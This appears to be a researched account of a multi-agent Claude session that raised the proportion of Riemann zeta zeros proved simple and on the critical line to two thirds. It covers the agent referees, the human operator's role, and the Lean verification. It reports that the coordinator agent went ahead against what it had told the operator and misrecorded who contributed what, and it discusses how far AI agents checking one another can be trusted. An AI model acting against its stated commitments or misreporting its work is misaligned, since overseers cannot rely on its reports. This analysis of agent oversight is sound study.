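This division leaves out two of the referees whose verdicts E2-pairs had read. Referee D had proved the identity that E2-pairs used to show that each zero on the line adds at most 1 to the trace. Referee C had already shown that at least three quarters of the zeros are distinct, using the rank of the whole matrix instead of E2's count of positive directions. E2-pairs may have taken the idea of using rank from referee C's verdict, or reached it independently during the 91 minutes for which no reasoning survives.

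## How the agents checked one another

Referees C and D, whose verdicts E2-pairs read, were part of a review the coordinator started within minutes of E2's report. Mathematicians took almost eighty years after Selberg's theorem to reach 41.7%, and E2 claimed to have passed that figure in one evening with tools from the 1970s. The coordinator called this "an extraordinary claim" and told Sumner "my prior is that it's wrong", according to Anthropic's transcripts.

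The coordinator suspected that zeros outside the window of heights E2 had studied might have supplied the positive directions that E2 attributed to the zeros inside. There are infinitely many zeros outside the window, and each adds a positive direction even if its weight in the test functions is only 10⁻⁵⁰. The coordinator also suspected that E2 had assumed the Riemann hypothesis in its calculation with primes without saying so.

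The coordinator launched three referees, A, B and C, and forbade them to read one another's work. Each received E2's proof and notes, one part of the argument to attack and a worked-out plan for attacking it. While the referees were running, the coordinator told Sumner, "I am not telling you half the zeros are on the line." It added that if all three approved, it would order a new derivation from scratch before saying anything stronger.

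### Three referees, three possible faults

Referee A checked whether zeros outside the window could distort the count. Its brief was to build a counterexample, so it invented sets of zeros with hundreds off the critical line, crowded around the window's edges, and none on the line. If the outside zeros could distort the count, E2's calculation would guarantee some zeros on the line in a set that had none. The result was negative every time, so the calculation never gave that false guarantee.

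This is because E2 counted only eigenvalues above a threshold. A zero with a weight of 10⁻⁵⁰ adds a positive direction, but that direction's eigenvalue is far below the threshold.

Referee B examined the primes. It showed that E2's double sum over prime powers reduces exactly to a mean value theorem of Montgomery and Vaughan, which in its usual form is

∫ |Σ *a*ₙ *n*^(*it*)|² *dt* = Σ |*a*ₙ|² (*T* + O(*n*))

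where *t* runs from *T* to 2*T* and the sums run over *n* up to *X*. The term with *T* comes from multiplying each wave by itself. The O(*n*) is an error of at most a constant times *n*, and it covers all the products of different waves. E2 used primes only up to (*T*/2π)^λ with λ below 1, so *n* is always smaller than *T* by a fixed power of *T*, and the error becomes negligible. No assumption about the zeros enters.

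Referee C checked the linear algebra and the counting. It wrote its own program for the explicit formula, and the two sides of the formula agreed to about one part in a hundred million. To test E2's method, it then altered the known zeros between heights 600 and 1,200 by doubling them all, moving all or half of them off the line in pairs, and placing several at the same height. The method never guaranteed more distinct zeros on the line than there actually were.

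C also had to apply the method to the Davenport–Heilbronn and Epstein functions, two of the control cases for which the hypothesis fails. Alpöge and Furman report that the method guaranteed too few zeros on the line for these functions, because their coefficients grow too fast for the mean value step. The argument passed, but the test was less demanding than it sounds, because a function with some zeros off the line contradicts a theorem about proportions only if the method guarantees more zeros on the line than the function has.

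C made the claim look even more surprising by extracting a second result from it. Besides showing that three quarters of the zeros are distinct, it concluded that at least half are simple. In the example of 1,200 zeros, there are at least 900 distinct ones. If *s* of these are simple, the other 900 − *s* each count at least twice, so

*s* + 2(900 − *s*) ≤ 1,200

and *s* is at least 600. C recorded this as a red flag, since a short argument now seemed to beat several records at once.

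All three referees reported that the argument survived in the part they had examined.

### A false premise and its repair

A had also found a mistake outside its assignment. E2's test functions overlap, and a table called the mass matrix records by how much. E2 had written that this matrix is almost a multiple of the identity, which would make the functions nearly perpendicular and equal in length. That is true for a flat shape with sharp edges, but E2 had smoothed the edges. With 1,200 test functions and smoothing over a tenth of the shape, about 120 of the matrix's eigenvalues are spread between zero and half the value E2 had assumed, and some are extremely close to zero.

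This mattered because E2's proof converted the Weil form to perpendicular coordinates, which involves dividing by the mass matrix. Dividing by numbers close to zero can greatly magnify a small error. The same kind of problem had produced the 33 spurious negative eigenvalues in E2's program two hours earlier. E2 had avoided it there by working with the original matrix, but then put the false statement in the proof.

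A proposed the same fix for the proof. The number of positive directions does not depend on the coordinates, and the Cauchy–Schwarz step holds for any symmetric matrix, so the argument can use the original matrix and omit the mass matrix. B noticed the gap independently.

After the first two verdicts, the coordinator read E2's proof and could not find a flaw in the main step. It then launched two more agents without waiting for the third verdict, contrary to what it had told Sumner. The missing verdict was probably B's, because B began searching the web more than an hour after A and C, and about 15 minutes before the new launches. If so, the coordinator went ahead without a verdict on the calculation on which the whole result depended. This probably did little harm, since one of the new agents had to rederive that calculation.

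That agent was given the statement to prove, had no network access, and was forbidden to read E2's proof. It quickly ran into the false premise and avoided the problem in two ways. One version changed the shape and spacing of the test functions to make them exactly perpendicular. The other kept E2's spacing but discarded the combinations of test functions for which the mass matrix is small. Both versions gave the same proportion as E2, with explicit error bounds.

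The agent could not settle what happens if one follows E2's text literally. It remarked that this would need something like the Lindelöf hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the size of the zeta function. E2's written proof therefore had a gap, but the theorem still held.

Referee D received a list of five technical gaps and could read the earlier verdicts. The coordinator suggested two repairs for the false premise, but D adopted A's repair instead and worked it out in full. D also replaced an approximate formula with an exact identity that the coordinator had proposed, and calculated an explicit bound on the effect of zeros outside the window.

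Smoothing the test functions has a small cost, which D worked out too. If η is the smoothed fraction of the shape, the guaranteed number of positive directions falls by a factor of about

1 − 0.27 λη

With η at one tenth and λ close to 1, the 900 in the example becomes about 876. The prover can make η as small as needed, so the limit is still 900 and the theorem still gives one half. D's approval was conditional on the main term of the squared norm being correct, and that term had been checked by B and in the new derivation.

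### The search for earlier work

All three of the first referees searched for the four authors whose work E2 had remembered as closest to its own, and found the 2024 paper by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh. Its main theorem concerns a function *F*(α) that Montgomery built from the differences between zeros. For α between 0 and 1, apart from small errors,

*F*(α) = *T*^(−2α) log *T* + α

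and *F*(−α) = *F*(α). To obtain E2's squared norm, one multiplies *F*(α) by 1 − |α|, integrates from −1 to 1 and multiplies by the number of zeros. The first term contributes 1 and the second contributes 1/3. The total is 4/3, and 4/3 of 1,200 is 1,600, the figure in the example. C wrote that this match with a published theorem made the claim "far harder to dismiss".

The coordinator also launched a literature agent early to find out why those authors had proved less from the same sum. It downloaded the source files of five recent papers and consulted several older ones. It confirmed E2's guess that those authors had needed nonnegative terms, and found no earlier work that used E2's combination of methods.

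The literature agent also improved the statement of the theorem. Goldston, Suriajaya and their colleagues count how many zeros share each height. A zero that is alone at its height must be simple and on the line, because every off-line zero has a partner at the same height. The agent noticed that E2's argument guarantees zeros of this kind, so E2 could have claimed that they were simple as well as distinct. The agent that wrote the paper verified this with a one-line count and made it the draft's main theorem. Anthropic's long account describes this as the only place where a downloaded paper contributed wording that survived.

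The literature search had gaps. The literature agent saw the key sum described as "Aryan's lemma" in a paper by Goldston and Suriajaya, but no agent working on the result opened Aryan's own paper, and the draft overlooked that Aryan's work came first. The agent also took the record for distinct zeros from the abstract of a 2015 paper and missed a higher one Ki and Lee had proved.

### A reader with only the draft

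The coordinator gave the finished draft on one half to a new subagent, which could consult published sources but not the session's other files. The subagent downloaded several papers and a table of zeros, and used the zeros to check the draft's matrix entry by entry. It returned fourteen corrections and recommended acceptance after minor revision, provided that an editor got another independent expert to read the draft.

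At least one correction did not last. The draft had credited Conrey, Ghosh and Gonek with the result that five sixths of the zeros are distinct if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The cold reader reassigned the credit to Montgomery's argument combined with the fact that multiplicities are whole numbers, but the published paper credits Conrey, Ghosh and Gonek.

The coordinator launched no second cold reader for the two-thirds version, so no agent gave the final draft the same kind of reading.

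### Two referees for two thirds

E2-pairs' rank–trace inequality is about matrices of any size and does not involve primes or zeros, which made it much easier to check than E2's argument. Referees X and Y began checking it while E2-pairs was still working out its consequences.

Y first received only the statement of the inequality and had to prove it before reading anything else. It saved a proof to disk in less than two minutes. Y organised the steps differently from E2-pairs and found a case where the two sides are equal, so no stronger inequality holds without extra conditions. It then tested the inequality on 100,000 random examples and several hundred that an optimiser had chosen to be as unfavourable as possible. None violated it. Y read the report by E2-pairs only after these tests, then checked its counting numerically and approved it. The printed paper uses Y's version of the proof.

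X checked the direction of every inequality in the original proof and examined the step from matrices to zeros. It noticed that the new argument, unlike E2's, depends on the scale of the matrix. If all 1,200 zeros are simple, on the line and too far apart to affect one another, then with the right scale every eigenvalue is 1, and the inequality guarantees 2 × 1,200 − 1,200 = 1,200 zeros. Doubling every entry of the matrix doubles the trace and quadruples the squared norm, so the guarantee becomes 2 × 2,400 − 4,800 = 0. E2's ratio gives 1,200 at both scales. The paper therefore had to fix the scale explicitly.

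X also found an error in its own brief. The coordinator had included a claim about the contribution of each off-line pair, and X showed that the claim can fail for individual pairs. The total error is negligible, and E2-pairs had not relied on the claim in its report.

### Why one referee said 0.93 and the other 0.4

Y gave a probability of 0.93 that two thirds of the zeros are on the line, assuming the prime calculation behind the one-half theorem was correct. X gave the inequality a probability of at least 0.99, but the unconditional theorem only about 0.4.

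X's figure of 0.4 includes the risk that the prime calculation was wrong, which Y's 0.93 excludes. If X had agreed with Y about the conditional step, X's figure would imply a probability of about 0.43 that the prime calculation was right (0.4 / 0.93). X had not examined that calculation, but B, D and the agent that rederived it had, and the main estimate matched a published theorem. Anyone who knew this had good reason to be more confident than X.

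Neither figure is a measured success rate. To know how reliable a confidence of 0.93 is, one would have to collect many claims to which the same model gave that confidence and count how many turned out to be true.

### How much the checks were worth

The table shows what each of the eight agents that checked the one-half and two-thirds results could read before it reached a conclusion.

| Checker | What it could read |
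|---|---|
| Referees A, B and C | E2's proof and notes, and the coordinator's plan of attack |
| Agent that derived the prime calculation again | The statement to be proved |
| Referee D | E2's proof, the earlier verdicts and the coordinator's analysis of the gaps |
| Cold reader | The draft and published sources |
| Referee X | The inequality, its proof and the coordinator's outline of how to apply it |
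| Referee Y | The bare inequality at first, and the report by E2-pairs after proving it |

The discovery of the false premise is the best evidence that dividing the work and keeping the referees apart was useful. A, B and the agent that repeated the derivation each found it without having read another's verdict, so their agreement is stronger evidence than it would be if they had discussed the proof. A found the problem even though its assignment was about something else and neither the coordinator nor E2 had listed it as a risk. A narrow assignment may have helped, because a referee who has to build a counterexample must work through the definitions in detail. Alpöge and Furman recommend giving each reviewer a specific way the proof might fail instead of asking for a general check, but they say their advice is based on "a sample of one".

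The main weakness is that every checker was an instance of the same model as the agents it checked. Fresh instances still caught E2's mistake, so instances do not always repeat one another's errors. But the coordinator, E2-pairs, X, Y and the agent that wrote the paper all failed to notice that the rank–trace inequality also gives two thirds for simple zeros on the line. Later instances did notice, so the model was capable of finding it. The earlier agents may have been looking for errors in the claim rather than for a stronger claim.

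The coordinator was a second influence the referees shared, since it chose what they should attack and gave most of them a plan. Both of its original suspicions were unfounded, and X's brief contained a false claim. The records contain no trial in which the coordinator gave the referees a deliberately faulty proof, which would have shown how often they approve a bad one. All eight checkers judged the results they examined to be correct, and later work by mathematicians and in Lean confirmed the theorem. But one correct outcome is weak evidence of how often such a review would fail.

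Other projects do not yet provide that number. Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University ran groups of agents on problems in optimization and the physical sciences, and had a fresh agent review every result. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), they report finding no major scientific error in the part of the work they checked themselves. They estimate that checking everything would take them months, and they describe the error rate of review by agents as an active research question with only early results.

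The coordinator's record of who had contributed what was also unreliable. It credited Y with simplifying the count of zeros in the two-thirds argument, but E2-pairs had written that simplification 15 minutes before Y read it. It also credited D with the repair of the false premise, which A had proposed. The second mistake reached the published paper, where Appendix B attributes the simplification to the fourth reviewer. This does not affect the proof, but it is misleading about the review, because A had found both the fault and the solution without seeing the other verdicts, which D had read.

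In its record of the two-thirds result, the coordinator noted that only other instances of itself had refereed the argument, and that nobody should describe the result as established until a human expert had examined it. After ten passes through the proof, it judged that it was "past the point where more of me looking at it adds information." Later instances did strengthen the theorem, but another approval from the same model could not rule out a mistake that all its instances shared. When the final draft arrived, the coordinator wrote that a person should read it next.

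## What the human operator contributed

Jarred Sumner was the only person in the session when the final draft arrived, and he could not referee it because he is not a mathematician. He contributed a series of short messages, several of which determined what the agents did next.

### Sumner's messages

The table lists Sumner's known messages in order. Anthropic's transcripts give exact times for four of them. The other times are estimates from the long account.

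| Time (2026, UTC) | What Sumner wrote or did | Function | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis | Starting the work | First session: 650 ideas, no proof |
| 3 August, about 00:00 | Asked Claude to resume and "take a big leap of faith in your capabilities" | Starting the work, encouragement | The coordinator objected |
| Soon after | "you need to believe in yourself" | Encouragement | The coordinator agreed to a full attempt |
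| First half hour | Interrupted the coordinator | Stopping work | Two subagents never ran |
| First half hour | Asked it to "explore new frontiers" and suggested three ideas | Choosing breadth | Ten lines of research outside the established programmes |
| Some hours later | Took the pattern of failures as momentum | Interpreting results | The coordinator corrected him |
| 3 August, morning | Asked what steps would bring a proof closer | Asking for a plan | The six-rung ladder |
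| Soon after | "Let's do all rungs now" | Choosing breadth | Work on every rung, including R4's |
| 3 August, 21:10 | "c and then let's come up with more ideas and directions" | Asking for new directions | R2c, then E1, E2, E3 and E5 |
| 4 August, before 08:24 | Asked whether the paper proved or disproved the hypothesis | Interpreting results | "Neither" |
| 4 August, about 08:21 | Asked the coordinator to guess his next request | Question | It guessed two thirds |
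| 4 August, 08:24 | "Push it to ⅔" | Setting the target | E2-kernel and E2-pairs |
| 4 August, 08:28 | "I'm going to you to solve RH though. Just FYI." | Restating the goal | The coordinator explained why it could not promise that |
| 4 August, 09:13 | "Keep going" | Encouragement | Three more subagents |
| After the final draft | Offered an agent to write an explainer | Offering help | The coordinator declined and wrote it itself |

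Three of these messages led directly to the theorem. When Sumner asked for all the rungs, he already knew that the coordinator considered the top two a moonshot. A more cautious operator might have asked for only the lower ones, and the coordinator might then never have launched R4, whose work E2 started from.

Sumner's 21:10 message began with "c", apparently choosing one of several options the coordinator had offered, and this became R2c's assignment on Beurling systems. The open-ended second half of the message mattered more, because it led the coordinator back to R4's result after twelve hours. The coordinator also offered to launch three further directions if Sumner would "say the word".

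Sumner's most specific instruction was "Push it to ⅔", but the coordinator had named that target first. Asked to guess his next request, it predicted that he would want two thirds, then 100%, then the hypothesis itself. It told him that two thirds was a well-posed problem, that its method could not reach 100%, and that the hypothesis was not a further step along the same path. He sent the instruction three minutes later. Alpöge and Furman describe his message in their appendix as a question about whether the constant could be pushed, but the log shows an instruction that specifies two thirds.

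"Keep going" had the least content of any of the operator's messages, but the coordinator responded to it by launching E2-gen and E2-HL, whose findings went into the paper, and R4v2, whose work on Weil positivity did not.

### The ideas he suggested and the work he stopped

Sumner suggested three mathematical ideas in the first half hour, and the coordinator assigned each to a subagent. The records do not show where he got the ideas.

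Two of the ideas drew on statistical physics. In 1952 T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang proved that, for a standard model of a ferromagnet, the zeros of a certain polynomial all lie on a circle. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function similarly all lie on one line, the critical line. One subagent tried to write the zeta function as a ferromagnet of this kind, so that the Lee–Yang theorem would put those zeros on the critical line. Another tried to combine the theorem with the theory of stable polynomials, which have no zeros in a chosen region. Both reported that their approach could not work.

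The third idea came from the Deuring–Heilbronn phenomenon, in which a zero in an exceptional position pushes other zeros away. A subagent examined how a single zero off the critical line would constrain the others, and arrived at results that were already known.

That evening the coordinator listed the ferromagnet attempt as one of two arguments that had been "one identity away" from a partial result, and proposed a new direction based on both. But this was one of the three directions the coordinator never launched, so none of Sumner's mathematical suggestions contributed to the theorem.

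Sumner's interruption stopped two subagents two minutes after they launched. One was to work on Weil positivity and the other on Jensen polynomials, which are built from the zeta function's coefficients and have only real roots if the hypothesis is true. Anthropic's long account gives no reason for the interruption. Sumner may have wanted less familiar approaches, since he also asked for "new frontiers" in that half hour. The interruption probably did little harm, because the coordinator returned to Weil positivity the next day and the third established programme, which did run, produced nothing useful.

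### Confidence and evidence

At the start of the second session, Sumner wanted a leap of faith, but the coordinator told him that none of the ideas left over from the first session was a partial proof. It argued that a proof either exists on the page and survives refereeing or does not, and that "confidence is not an input to that". It also said it would never report the hypothesis as solved without a proof that had passed the same hostile review.

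Sumner answered that the coordinator needed to believe in itself. The coordinator then agreed to make a full attempt, provided it could tell him truthfully what came of it, even if nothing did. Alpöge and Furman recommend agreeing on such terms at the start of any similar project.

Both of them had a point, because confidence can't make an invalid argument valid, but it can affect how many approaches a model tries before it gives up. The coordinator's expectations were too low. It later recalled telling Sumner at the outset that the realistic ceiling was "small unconditional dents", but the session raised a record by twenty-five percentage points.

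Sumner relied on the coordinator to explain what the results meant, and it corrected him several times. When the first waves of subagents all failed in similar ways, he took this as progress. The coordinator replied that the subagents had only rederived what experts already believed, and that "honing in on where the wall is" was different from finding a door.

Later, while a subagent was writing the paper on one half, Sumner asked whether it proved or disproved the hypothesis. "Neither. Flatly, unambiguously," the coordinator answered. It said a theorem about proportions was zero evidence either way, and that it would contradict anyone who claimed otherwise, "including a future version of me". "Zero evidence" is slightly too strong, because the theorem rules out the possibility that most of the zeros are off the line. Anyone who had taken that possibility seriously should now think the hypothesis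 a little more likely. But the theorem leaves open whether a small share of the zeros is off the line, so the answer was sensible for someone who might have mistaken the paper for a proof.

Four minutes after asking for two thirds, Sumner reminded the coordinator that he still expected it to solve the hypothesis. The coordinator replied that "nothing in the family of arguments we've been running" could do so, and called this a theorem supported by six explicit counterexamples. That was a bold claim, since only other instances of Claude had examined the results. It promised to keep trying whenever he asked, and to report success only once it had succeeded.

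The Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the hypothesis in November. In *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) attributes the claim to a mathematician at the company and calls for a new way to judge which mathematical questions and answers matter. The coordinator had ruled out only the kinds of argument it had tried, so a different kind of proof would not contradict its findings.

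These exchanges mattered because Sumner could not check the answers himself. If the coordinator had gone along with his optimism and told him that the hypothesis was proved, he would have needed an outside expert to learn otherwise. The coordinator never did this in the published exchanges, though Anthropic chose which ones to publish.

### Whether encouragement helped

In its announcement, Anthropic says that Sumner's encouragement "seems to have helped" Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make meaningful progress. This fits the order of events, in which the coordinator objected to the first request, then launched a broad search after Sumner pressed it. Alpöge and Furman conclude that encouragement was useful because it "licensed breadth", but that it was no substitute for checking.

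But telling the coordinator to believe in itself also made clear that Sumner still wanted it to try. A neutral message, such as "I understand, please try anyway", might have worked just as well. "Keep going" was likewise both encouragement and permission to use more time and computing power.

Sumner's encouragement could have affected E2 and E2-pairs only through their briefs. Each brief opened with "Research mathematician, maximal effort". The coordinator asked its subagents for effort, much as Sumner had asked it, but did not tell them to believe in themselves.

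Sumner's encouragement may also have misdirected effort. He kept asking for the hypothesis itself, and after E2's report more of the new subagents worked on that than on improving the one-half theorem. A mathematician might have moved more of them to the result already within reach.

In a footnote to the announcement, Anthropic says that a prompt with similar encouragement also helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture. This conjecture concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if that determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another set of polynomial formulas must reverse the map.

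Levent Alpöge, who later verified the proof about the zeta function, found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5 on 19 July, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. This is weak evidence that encouragement affected the later session, because the problem and the model were different, the operator was a mathematician, and the footnote does not compare the prompt with a neutral one.

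Other researchers have used similar prompts. Willison (2026), in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, quotes several from a project in which Anthropic researchers looked for flaws in encryption methods. One researcher complained that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Most of the quoted prompts contain no praise and instead tell Claude not to switch to an easier target, and to look for something better than existing methods. If prompts like these help, it may be because they rule out a smaller goal, as "Push it to ⅔" did.

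A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, points to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions by writing and improving programs. AlphaEvolve's published notebooks include the prompt "Good luck, I believe in you", and the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano has said that encouragement helps the system. The commenter doubts that it helps publicly available models in the same way, but suggests that wording could matter for models that vary how much they reason about each request. A prompt might change how such a model uses its reasoning allowance, although it cannot raise the limit.

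All of these examples come from projects that succeeded. If people routinely encourage models when they give them hard problems, encouraging prompts will appear in successful projects whether or not they have any effect. To tell whether they help, one would need to know how often the same prompts accompany failures.

Anthropic has not published a run of the August session without the encouragement. One such run would reveal little, because two runs with identical prompts can end differently. A proper test would start many sessions from the same files, with the same model and computing budget. The operator would send encouraging messages in half of them, and in the other half neutral messages that asked for the same work at the same times. The comparison should count false proofs as well as theorems, since encouragement might make a model more likely to accept a bad argument.

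### Three accounts of his role

The announcement says that Sumner's input was mostly encouragement and that he left the mathematical choices to Claude. On 13 August, Anthropic corrected the post's history of the mathematics but left this description unchanged. The description is right that he supplied almost no mathematics, but it omits the messages that changed the direction of the work. Between 08:24 and 12:14 on 4 August, a period for which the transcripts account for every human message, he sent three: a target, a reminder of his larger goal, and "Keep going". Encouragement may have made up a larger share of his messages during the rest of the session, which Anthropic has published only in part.

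In the long account, Claude calls the operator's part in the two main steps "thin in content and decisive in direction". This fits the evidence best, though he was often choosing among options the coordinator had set out. Each time he chose to go further, but the coordinator had proposed the ladder before he asked for every rung, and it had named two thirds before he did.

The paper's acknowledgments, written in Claude's voice, call Sumner "in every meaningful sense the paper's human co-author". This properly credits him with starting the investigation and insisting on a real attempt. But mathematicians normally expect a co-author to have contributed to the argument or to be able to vouch for it, and neither is true of Sumner. His name is not on the byline. A note on the first page describes his role more exactly, as having "posed the problem and guided the investigation".

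### Who decided what

Sumner chose the goals. He picked the problem, had Claude try again after the first session failed, and insisted on an attempt when the coordinator objected. He also decided to pursue every rung, to look for new directions and to aim for two thirds.

The coordinator decided how to pursue those goals. It chose the lines of research, except for the three ideas that Sumner suggested and the option he picked at 21:10, and it decided how many subagents to launch and what to put in their briefs. It sent E2's claim to referees within minutes, without waiting for Sumner to ask. It also commissioned the paper and decided how strongly to state the result.

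The subagents chose their methods and could reject what their briefs told them, as both E2 and E2-pairs did.

The best evidence of how long Claude could work without direction is from the morning of 4 August, when Sumner sent "Keep going" at 09:13 and then nothing for at least three hours. In that time E2-pairs went from its first experiments to the bound of two thirds, and the coordinator dealt with the server error and launched the referees.

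It is less clear that Claude would have set itself that target. The coordinator had judged two thirds to be a well-posed problem, but a subagent was already writing up one half when Sumner asked for more. R4's result had also gone unused until he asked for new ideas. The session shows that Claude could carry out a research programme with very little human direction, but not that it would have kept raising its aims without Sumner's requests.

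Anthropic also made choices that do not appear in the transcripts. It trained the model, let an employee use it in Claude Code before release, and allowed the two sessions to use 31 million output tokens. Someone outside the company could have typed the same messages in August but would not have had access to that model. Afterwards Anthropic had its own mathematicians examine the proof, and it decided when to announce the result and which parts of the record to publish.

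## From the agents' draft to a checked theorem

In the six days between the session's final draft and Anthropic's announcement, further Claude instances strengthened the theorem, and other people at the company began checking it.

### Two thirds for simple zeros

The first circulated draft showed only that at least half of the zeros are both simple and on the line, and that at least three quarters are distinct. The new instances, acting as referees, noticed that sorting the zeros differently yields better lower bounds for both from the rank–trace inequality.

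E2-pairs had split its matrix into one part for the zeros on the line and another for the off-line pairs. The new referees moved the multiple zeros on the line into the second part, which left only simple zeros in the first. A multiple zero and an off-line pair each count as at least two zeros, so the argument can treat them alike.

In the example with 1,200 zeros, let *s* be the number of simple zeros on the line. Let *k* be the number of multiple zeros on the line, each counted once, plus the number of off-line pairs. Then

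*s* + 2*k* ≤ 1,200

With a trace of 1,200 and a squared norm of 1,600, the rank–trace inequality becomes

3*s* + 4*k* ≥ 4 × 1,200 − 1,600 = 3,200

Subtracting twice the first line from the second gives *s* ≥ 800, so at least two thirds of the zeros are simple and on the critical line. Subtracting it once gives *s* + *k* ≥ 1,000. There are at least *s* + *k* distinct zeros, so at least five sixths are distinct.

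Conrey, Ghosh and Gonek obtained five sixths in 1998 by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Their argument uses the inequality *m*² ≥ 3*m* − 2, where *m* is a multiplicity. The inequality holds for every whole number but fails for 1.5, and neighbouring simple zeros can produce eigenvalues like that, so it can't be applied to each eigenvalue. The regrouped proof avoids this problem by using only the rank and trace of the simple part.

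Several more instances confirmed the change before anyone adopted it. The stronger figures were already in Claude's own preprint, dated 10 August.

### The human check

Alpöge and Furman read the argument in detail, checked it independently and condensed it. Claude's preprint had five main theorems and a section of numerical illustrations. The 21 August version has two theorems and no numerical section, and its title now mentions simple zeros.

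Brian Conrey and Daniel Goldston read the manuscript and sent comments. Both were well placed to find a mistake, since Conrey had set the 1989 record and Goldston had helped describe the obstacle that Claude's agents overcame. But Alpöge and Furman thank them only for a careful reading, and name only themselves as having verified the proof. Alpöge and Furman both work for Anthropic, so a sceptical reader might want a check independent of the company.

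### What the computer checked

Such a check exists in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and from what comes before it, and anyone can run it. Eric Easley, also on Anthropic's staff, directed the translation of the proof into Lean and worked on it with Claude. They had a version ready to accompany the preprint less than a week after the session's final draft.

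The main statement is short. For every ε > 0 there is a height *T*₀ such that, for all *T* ≥ *T*₀,

(2/3 − ε) × *N*(*T*, 2*T*) ≤ *N*₀ˢ(*T*, 2*T*)

*N*(*T*, 2*T*) is the number of nontrivial zeros with heights between *T* and 2*T*, counted with multiplicity, and *N*₀ˢ(*T*, 2*T*) is the number of those that are simple and on the critical line. The theorem does not specify how large *T*₀ is. A second theorem gives the same result for all heights from 0 to *T*. Other theorems give five sixths for distinct zeros and the slightly higher constants from the cosine shape.

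A correct Lean theorem can still prove less than its title suggests, for instance if it assumes a difficult step as a hypothesis. According to Alpöge and Furman, these theorems have no hypotheses. They depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the code contains no "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing proof. Some of the number theory came from an existing project on the prime number theorem. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, lacked von Neumann's trace inequality and Sylvester's law of inertia for these matrices, so both had to be proved as well.

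The code could also define its terms in an unexpected way. If its "zeros" were not the zeros of the zeta function, the kernel would still accept the proof. To help catch this, someone writes the intended statements in a short, separate file that uses only Mathlib's definitions, and a tool called comparator tests whether the long proof establishes exactly those statements. A mathematician then needs to read only the short file to know what the computer has checked. Anthropic reports that the proof passes this test.

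The Lean proof also covers two extensions. One gives the same proportions for any fixed Dirichlet *L*-function, a relative of the zeta function whose series has numerators that follow a repeating pattern. The other concerns the derivative of the "completed" zeta function, a version with the same nontrivial zeros and a simpler symmetry. At least 85.8% of the derivative's zeros are simple and on the critical line, up from 79.9%. A better test function raises the bound to 86.9%.

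There is no Lean proof of the paper's remark that, on average over a large family of Dirichlet *L*-functions, at least 81.1% of the zeros are simple and on the critical line and at least 90.5% are distinct. The figures are higher because averaging lets the calculation use more primes. Alpöge and Furman say the result has been checked by independent derivations, but they omit the details, so it is the least secure claim about zeros in the paper.

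Lean checks only part of the argument that the method can never prove more than about 68.18%. Some of the numerical bounds come from a separate program, and one short step is done on paper. The main theorems do not depend on this limit.

*Proof Perplexity* (2026) later used the Lean code to test a measure of how hard each step of a proof would be to recover from the library and the earlier steps. The measure normally requires the log of an automated prover's search, but Claude had left no such log, so the researchers had to assign the values from the finished proof.

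### From "Claude" to two human authors

The preprint of 10 August has a single author, "Claude". According to a note on its first page, Claude produced and verified the argument, and Alpöge and Furman take responsibility for "its communication". Eleven days later, their names were in the byline. The new note says that Claude discovered and wrote the argument, and that the listed authors verified the proof and take responsibility "for its content".

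This is a much stronger commitment, because in the first version no person had accepted responsibility for whether the theorem was true. The paper does not explain the change, but journals and preprint servers generally do not accept an AI system as an author because it cannot be held responsible for mistakes.

The revised introduction still describes the paper's author as a large language model, and the acknowledgments still thank Alpöge and Furman as though they were not its authors. A reader who skipped the first-page note could be confused about who the authors are.

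Alpöge and Furman also corrected the credit to earlier mathematicians. Claude's preprint did not mention Aryan in the abstract and cited him only with a "see also" in the introduction. The revised abstract names him first. Aryan had evaluated the sum that the argument needs. He had also deduced that two thirds of the zeros are simple, assuming that few zeros lie far from the line, so his work was closer to Claude's theorem than the preprint suggested.

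### Reactions and better bounds

Public comment in August was more concerned with what the theorem did not do. Howlett's article in Scientific American reported Maynard's doubts about the method and said the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier, though neither point was a criticism of the proof. The article also called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of prime numbers.

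Other mathematicians responded by working on the problem, and Lamzouri published a simpler proof in September. A second proof helps mathematicians see which parts of the first were necessary, which the Lean check could not do because it only confirms that the steps are valid.

Improvements to the constants were small. *More than 83.69% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function are distinct*, which cites Claude's preprint, raised that figure from 83.62%. In October, a paper by Knausgård reached 83.9% for distinct zeros and 67.35% for simple zeros on the critical line, according to its title in the bibliography of *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026).

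### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he and Claude had found together. The proof also establishes the generalized Riemann hypothesis, that the nontrivial zeros of every Dirichlet *L*-function lie on the critical line.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. The first and hardest is to show that, for arbitrarily large *Y*, certain combinations of sums over the primes stay below roughly √*x* at every point *x* from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2). The second step shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would break this limit, because it would cause fluctuations that grow faster than √*x*, and the positive weights in the combinations prevent these fluctuations from cancelling. The last step uses the mirror symmetry of the zeros to rule out any to the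 left as well.

Alpöge and Claude proved the upper limit using a chain of about √*x* theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude suggested the chain's length. Alpöge also describes the argument as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's alternative proof of the finite-field case that Weil had already proved.

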